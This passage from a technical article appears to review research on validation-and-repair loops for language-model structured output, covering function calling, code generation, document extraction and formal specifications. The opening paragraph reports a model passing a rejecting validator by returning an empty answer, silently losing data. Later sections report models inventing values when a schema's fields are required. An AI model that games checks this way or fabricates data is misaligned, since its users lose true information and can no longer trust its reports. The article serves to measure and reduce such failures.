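This only works for recorded failures, and a loop can lose data without recording any. In the sarcoma pipeline, a model whose quotation the validator has rejected can pass on the next attempt by returning an empty answer. The program then stores the fact as not mentioned in the report, and the case is not counted among the 6,287 failures. The medical reviewers in that study checked only non-empty answers, so nobody knows how often this happened.

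## Tests against known answers: valid outputs that are wrong

The loop does not record some errors, such as the sarcoma facts lost to empty answers. Finding them requires a known answer for each field, which usually means that a person has read the source.

With known answers, a researcher can sort every output by whether it was right before the repair and right afterwards:

| | Right after repair | Wrong after repair |
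|---|---|---|
| Right before repair | Kept | Damaged |
| Wrong before repair | Corrected | Still wrong |

The change in accuracy is the share of outputs corrected minus the share damaged. A loop that raises accuracy by 10 points may have corrected 10 outputs in 100 and damaged none, or corrected 25 and damaged 15. The studies that compare validity before and after repair don't provide numbers for any of the four cells, because a validator passes both the true and the false repair of the shop's order. The table is most useful when filled in separately for each field, because a record that was wrong both before and after the repair may have gained a correct date and lost a correct phone number.

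### Function calls after an interface change

Rules work best when a wrong output also looks wrong. Chattopadhyay, Halder and Roy (2026) tested such a case in *Robust Function Calling for LLM Agents Under Interface Drift*. Developers often change a function's interface after a model has started using it. The researchers imitated these changes by renaming parameters, adding outdated examples to the descriptions and listing decoy functions with similar descriptions. They then had Qwen3.5 9B, a small open model, make calls whose correct form they knew.

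The validator checked the function's name, the required fields and the structure of the arguments. If it rejected a call, the model got one chance to repair it. The repair prompt included the conversation, a summary of the function, the rejected call and the errors. If the call named no function, the model first had to choose one from the list.

Some calls had been right with the old interface and went wrong with the new one. There were 22 of these on DICE-BENCH, a set of conversations among several people, and 45 on BFCL, a set of single requests. The validator detected 20 of the 22 and all 45, and repair corrected 19 and 33. Including the calls that the model had already got wrong with the old interface makes the validator look less thorough:

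| | DICE-BENCH | BFCL |
|---|---|---|
| All calls | 300 | 200 |
| Correct with the new interface | 215 | 116 |
| Wrong, and the validator could see it | 63 | 73 |
| Valid but wrong | 22 | 11 |
| Corrected by repair | 29 | 45 |
| Damaged by repair | 0 | 0 |
| Correct at the end | 244 (81.3%) | 161 (80.5%) |

About 9% of the calls that the validator accepted at once were wrong on each benchmark (22 of 237 and 11 of 127).

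Repairs damaged no correct calls because the program repaired only rejected calls, and the published counts imply that every rejected call was wrong. A validator that also rejected correct calls would not give the same protection.

Sending the same request again raised accuracy by only one or two points, but this was not a fair test of blind retrying because the researchers ran everything at temperature zero. Results also varied by model. Llama 4 Scout often named no function even when asked to choose again, and repair recovered only 1 of its 11 misses. GPT-4o mini lost just 2.5 points to the new interface and regained 2.0.

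Even checking against the answer key produced false alarms. In earlier runs with three other models, 13 calls were still marked wrong after repair, but 11 of them differed from the key only in format or wording, such as "AI" instead of "artificial intelligence".

### Programs that run and return the wrong number

A rule can easily detect a missing function name but not a wrong unit or the wrong group of people in a statistic. In *Can Coding Agents Reproduce Official Statistics?*, Claude Sonnet 5 wrote programs to answer 30 questions from the database of Eurostat, the EU's statistical office. The experiment had four arms, each of which ran every question three times. Two arms allowed up to three attempts. One of these returned an error message if the program crashed, broke a safety rule or printed its output in the wrong form. The other resent the original request without comment. The published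 counts give this breakdown:

| | Error messages | Blind retries |
|---|---|---|
| Passed on the first attempt | 70 | 74 |
| Of these, wrong | 15 (21%) | 15 (20%) |
| Tried again | 20 | 15 |
| Passed after a retry | 20 | 13 |
| Of these, wrong | 6 (30%) | 3 (23%) |
| Correct at the end | 69 of 90 | 69 of 90 |

The model rewrote 20 programs after an error message. All of them then ran, but six gave a wrong answer, a larger share than among the programs that passed the first time. In theory, such a difference means that repair raises the overall share of wrong answers, but 20 programs are too few to establish the difference. The messages described only faults that had stopped a program, so the model could not learn from them that it had picked the wrong unit.

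Giving the model better information before its first attempt helped more with such errors. In the other two arms, which allowed a single attempt, adding a description of the dataset's codes and units to the prompt raised correct answers from 25 to 46 out of 90 and cut answers about the wrong category or group from 39 to 4.

In a first run of this experiment, the scoring program required a field name and a unit format that the prompt did not specify. This lowered the result for the arm with error messages by 23.4 points, although many of the figures were right.

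### Values extracted from documents

In *ExtractBench*, Ferguson, Pennington and colleagues (2026) tested six models on a task closer to the shop's order, in which the model reads a document and fills in a schema. People spent 67.9 hours preparing the correct records for 35 PDF files, including loan agreements, CVs, research papers and company reports. The records contain 12,867 values.

The scoring method distinguishes fields that hold a value, hold `null` or are absent, so it can separate omitted values from invented ones. A value is omitted if the correct record has it but the reply lacks the field, and invented if the reply has a value where the correct record has `null`. In the shop's order, the missing cables are an omission, and a delivery date that the customer never gave would be an invention. Ferguson and colleagues point out that the two carry different risks, since an omission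 loses true information and an invention adds false information. Their main results count both as failed fields, so they don't show which was more common.

Of the 210 replies, 107 were valid. In these, 72.9% of the fields were correct, but Ferguson and colleagues warn that the valid replies mostly came from the easier documents. Records of sports results had the highest share of valid replies (27 of 30), but only 12.5% of their fields counted as correct, partly because a few errors inside a long nested list can make the whole list count as wrong. None of the 42 replies for company reports, whose schema has 369 fields, was valid.

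These tests did not use a repair loop. Of the 103 invalid replies, 31 failed because of a stray comma, which code could have removed. But removing a comma doesn't correct a reply's values, so accuracy would probably have improved less than validity.

The providers' own structured output modes did worse than putting the schema in the prompt. Valid replies fell from 107 to 77, mainly because all three providers rejected the schema for CVs. On loan agreements, GPT-5 still returned valid records, but its share of correct fields dropped from 86.9% to 70.0%.

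Those models date from 2025 and have since been replaced. More recent scores come from a different benchmark with the same name, which covers 370 business documents totaling 4,869 pages. In LlamaIndex's *Introducing ExtractBench*, the best of 14 systems reached an F1 score of 95.6% on extracted values, at 8.1 cents a page. That system is LlamaIndex's own product, so the ranking needs independent confirmation. Even at this score, many records would contain a mistake. If each value independently had a 95.6% chance of being right, a record with 20 values would be entirely right only 41% of the time. Real errors tend to cluster in difficult documents, so the true share of fully correct records is probably higher.

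*SO-Bench* measured the gap between valid and fully correct records in data that models extracted from images. The strongest models, which are also from 2025, followed the schema more than 95% of the time, but at most about 19% of their records were right in every field, even when small differences in wording counted as matches. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, 96.5% of records were valid, 62.7% of fields were right, and 8.7% of records were completely right.

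### Checking values against the source

Checking whether each value appears in the source should catch some invented values. *PARSE* (Shrimal, Jain and colleagues, 2025) describes a loop built at Amazon that does this and also checks that every required field is present and that each value obeys the schema's limits. If a check fails, the model receives the details and tries again.

They ran five models with and without the loop. The table gives the lowest and highest accuracy among the models, all with the original schemas:

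| Source | Without the loop | With the loop |
|---|---|---|
| Retail conversations | 72.5–76.0% | 84.0–91.0% |
| Dialogues with an assistant | 83.2–92.3% | 88.9–94.2% |
| Web pages | 19.3–25.7% | 82.7–90.8% |

These are large gains in accuracy, not just in validity. But Shrimal and colleagues always ran the three checks together, so the effect of the source check alone is unknown. The version without the loop also made only one attempt.

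The gain on web pages is particularly hard to explain. In the paper's example, a page title contains the car name "2010 Subaru Legacy 2.5 i 4dr Sedan", and the correct answer is "2010 Subaru Legacy". The version without the loop copied the longer name. None of the three checks, as the paper describes them, would reject that name, because it appears word for word in the source and the original schema requires only text.

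Another example shows why a simple text search is not enough. A customer asks for sales figures for a product in Italy but gives no period. The assistant asks which period, offering "last week" and "MTD" (month to date) as examples. The version without the loop filled in "MTD", which a search would find in the conversation although the customer never chose it. The full system returned no record, probably because some of its checks use a language model, which can distinguish the customer's words from the assistant's.

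The loop also took longer. On web pages, the average time for Claude 3.7 Sonnet rose from 9 to 26 seconds.

### Required fields that the source cannot fill

Some errors in extraction come from the schema itself, as in Usman's test with a post that had no visible replies. The full results show how much a schema that permits `null` or "insufficient evidence" changed the share of invented reactions:

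| Model | Invented in prose | Invented when `null` was allowed | Invented when fields were required |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nine open-weight models | 65–100% | 60–100% | 100% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 55% | 58% | 0% (always broke the schema) |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 98% | 90% | 90% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0% | 9% | 13% (broke the schema in 39 of 53 trials) |
| GPT-5.5 | 2% | 0% | 100% |

Among the results with a schema, only GPT-5.5 with `null` allowed had no invented reactions and no broken schemas, so developers should allow `null` and test whether their model uses it.

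The type of field matters too. In a second test, models filled in a record about a customer's phone call that nobody had transcribed. When the fields were required, GPT-5.5 invented the customer's mood, chosen from a fixed list, in all 20 trials. It invented complaints in 3 of 20 trials and never invented a quotation. The quotation field accepted any text, so the model wrote that no quotation was available. A fixed list allows such an answer only if the developer includes it. When given the transcript, the four models that Usman checked filled in every field correctly.

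The three Claude models invented nothing about the phone call, although Sonnet 4.6 had invented reactions to the post in 90% of trials. A good result on one kind of record is therefore weak evidence of how a model will do on another.

A warning in the prompt is not a reliable substitute for a better schema. An instruction not to infer people's feelings cut inventions in prose output from 39% to 4%. When the output had required fields, the same instruction made no difference for four of the six models tested, though each model had only ten trials.

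A repair loop would also send back honest answers other than Claude Haiku's refusals. A grounding rule would reject "No quote available" because the phrase does not occur in the customer's file. Claude Opus 4.8 sometimes replied with its own small JSON record giving the status as "insufficient_data", which a strict validator would reject. Usman did not run a repair loop, so the effect of reprompting after these answers is unknown.

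Sharpton, Davis and Alexiev (2026), in *A practical risk framework for large language model use*, advise biologists to record missing facts with a fixed code such as "NR". Usman suggests a check that would flag every required schema field that has a fixed list of values but no way to report missing evidence. This check needs no model and runs once, before any data arrives.

### Meaning that a formal check misses

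Some formal checks are much stricter than a JSON schema and still miss changes in meaning. Amrollahi, Lopez and Barrett (2026), in *Faithful Autoformalization via Roundtrip Verification and Repair*, had models translate 227 traffic and wildlife rules from Texas law into logical formulas. They had no correct formulas to compare with, so they used a round trip:

1. A model translates the rule into a formula.
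2. A new call translates the formula back into English without seeing the original rule.
3. Another call translates that English into a second formula.
4. The solver Z3 determines whether the two formulas are equivalent.

If they are not, a model decides which translation went wrong and explains why. The program repairs that translation, repeats the later ones and checks again, for up to three rounds.

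This check cannot detect some omissions. If the first formula leaves out a condition, the English and the second formula leave it out too. Similarly, a model could turn the shop's two-line record into a sentence and back into a record, and the two records would match because both lack the cables.

To estimate how often the meaning had changed, Amrollahi and colleagues used a separate language model to compare each original rule with the English from step 2. They counted a rule as drifted if the two texts contradicted each other or seemed unrelated. They ran Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.2 on both sets of rules, which gave 453 translations. Pooling their published counts gives these results:

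| | Before repair | After repair |
|---|---|---|
| Equivalent formulas | 258 (57%) | 378 (83%) |
| Equivalent, but the meaning drifted | 39 of 258 (15%) | 57 of 378 (15%) |
| Drifted, whatever the solver's verdict | 86 (19%) | 80 (18%) |

Repair raised the pass rate by 26 percentage points but lowered the share of drifted rules by only about one point. This is partly because Claude most often identified the third step as the faulty one, and repairing that step changes the second formula, which exists only for the check, but not the first.

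The verdict is still somewhat informative. Across all the repair methods tested, about 16% of the rules judged equivalent had drifted, compared with 29% of the others.

The measure of drift is rough, however. In a small test, one of the researchers judged 25 of Claude's formulas without seeing the solver's results. Of these, 13 of the 14 that had passed the check were faithful to the rule, as were 8 of the 11 that had failed. The other 3 failures had one detail wrong. If this sample is typical, most failures were false alarms, and many of the repairs corrected the check's own translations, not real mistakes.

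The quality of the diagnosis clearly affected the pass rate. GPT-5.2 attributed the failure to the first step in 83% of its diagnoses for traffic rules and 97% for wildlife rules. When Claude made the diagnoses and GPT-5.2 did everything else, the number of equivalent pairs rose from 124 to 136 of 150 for traffic and from 60 to 72 of 76 for wildlife.

### Correct outputs that repair damages

Few studies count damaged outputs. *Repairing LLM-Generated Specifications with Deterministic Diagnosis* does so for formal specifications, which are logic, scheduling or planning problems written in a language that a solver can run. The researchers compared two methods, each with one round of repair:

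- **Model review:** the model looks for errors in its own specification and rewrites it. If the specification doesn't run, the model gets the solver's error message.
- **Coded rules:** code looks for errors, for instance by comparing the number of objects in the problem text with the number in the specification. The model then repairs what the rules found. The program keeps the new version only if it still runs and the rules find fewer errors in it.

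Model review broke 1,006 of 8,559 correct specifications (11.8%), while the method with coded rules broke 110 of 8,528 (1.3%). On the planning problems, model review broke more specifications (254) than it corrected (159), while the method with coded rules broke 12 and corrected 104.

On logic problems, the coded rules wrongly flagged 42.6% of the correct specifications, while model review wrongly flagged 90.6%. The rules' false alarms did little damage because the program's acceptance test rejected 94.6% of the rewrites that would have turned a correct answer into a wrong one. Without this test, accuracy on logic problems fell by 5.1 points. Adding the test to model review raised its accuracy by only 1.1 points on average, so good rules and a test of the repaired version were both necessary.

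A loop for JSON records could use the same kind of test and keep the old reply unless the new one has fewer errors. This would stop some careless rewrites, but it would accept the false repair of the shop's order because that repair clears every error.

No published study appears to count the correct values that a reprompt made wrong in records extracted from documents. The nearest figures are Hu and colleagues' counts of unrelated edits to function calls, but those counts don't show how many of the edits were errors. The 1% risk per field in the earlier calculation is therefore still an assumption. A developer can measure the real rate by taking a sample of repaired records and comparing every field of the first and last replies with the source.

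### Changing a value only when there is good evidence

Damage can also be limited by deciding about each field separately, with a cautious default. Kotte (2026), in *PromptPort*, does this for descriptions of photographs, from which six small open models extract the camera, the lens and four settings. Code first cleans up each record by removing code fences, fixing commas and standardising units. A small trained classifier then reads the description and each record, and estimates the probability that each value is right. The program starts with the record from the best single model and applies these rules to each field:

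- Keep the value if its probability is high enough.
- Replace it with another model's value if that value has a high probability and is clearly more likely to be right.
- Return `null` if no value is likely enough.

Kotte tested the system on 37,346 descriptions:

| Method | F1 |
|---|---|
| Best single model, strict parsing | 0.685 |
| The same model after the clean-up | 0.745 |
| Field-by-field choice | 0.890 |
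| Best possible choice, using the known answers | 0.896 |

The program replaced 23.4% of the values, and 87.2% of the replacements were correct. About 3% of all fields ended up with a wrong replacement. Some of those fields had already been wrong, so replacements introduced errors in at most about 3% of fields. The program left 8.7% of the fields empty, which avoided an error in 91.3% of those cases. Fewer than 1% of all fields lost a correct value this way.

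The classifier needs a lot of data. Kotte trained it on 248,964 labelled examples, all about photographs, and a different kind of record would need new examples. The classifier also needs the source as input. When Kotte gave it only the extracted records, its F1 was 0.695, barely better than that of the best single model with strict parsing.

PromptPort never reprompts a model and instead takes its alternative values from other models. A repair loop could use the first reply and the repaired one as the two candidates, although Kotte did not test this. In the shop's order, the program would then keep the total of 140 unless the classifier rated 120 clearly more likely. The classifier should not do so, because the customer's message gives the total as €140.

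Kotte's system uses `null` both for a fact missing from the description and for an uncertain value. A shop would need to store these cases separately, because an employee can settle an uncertain delivery date by reading the customer's message but has to ask the customer if the message gives no date.
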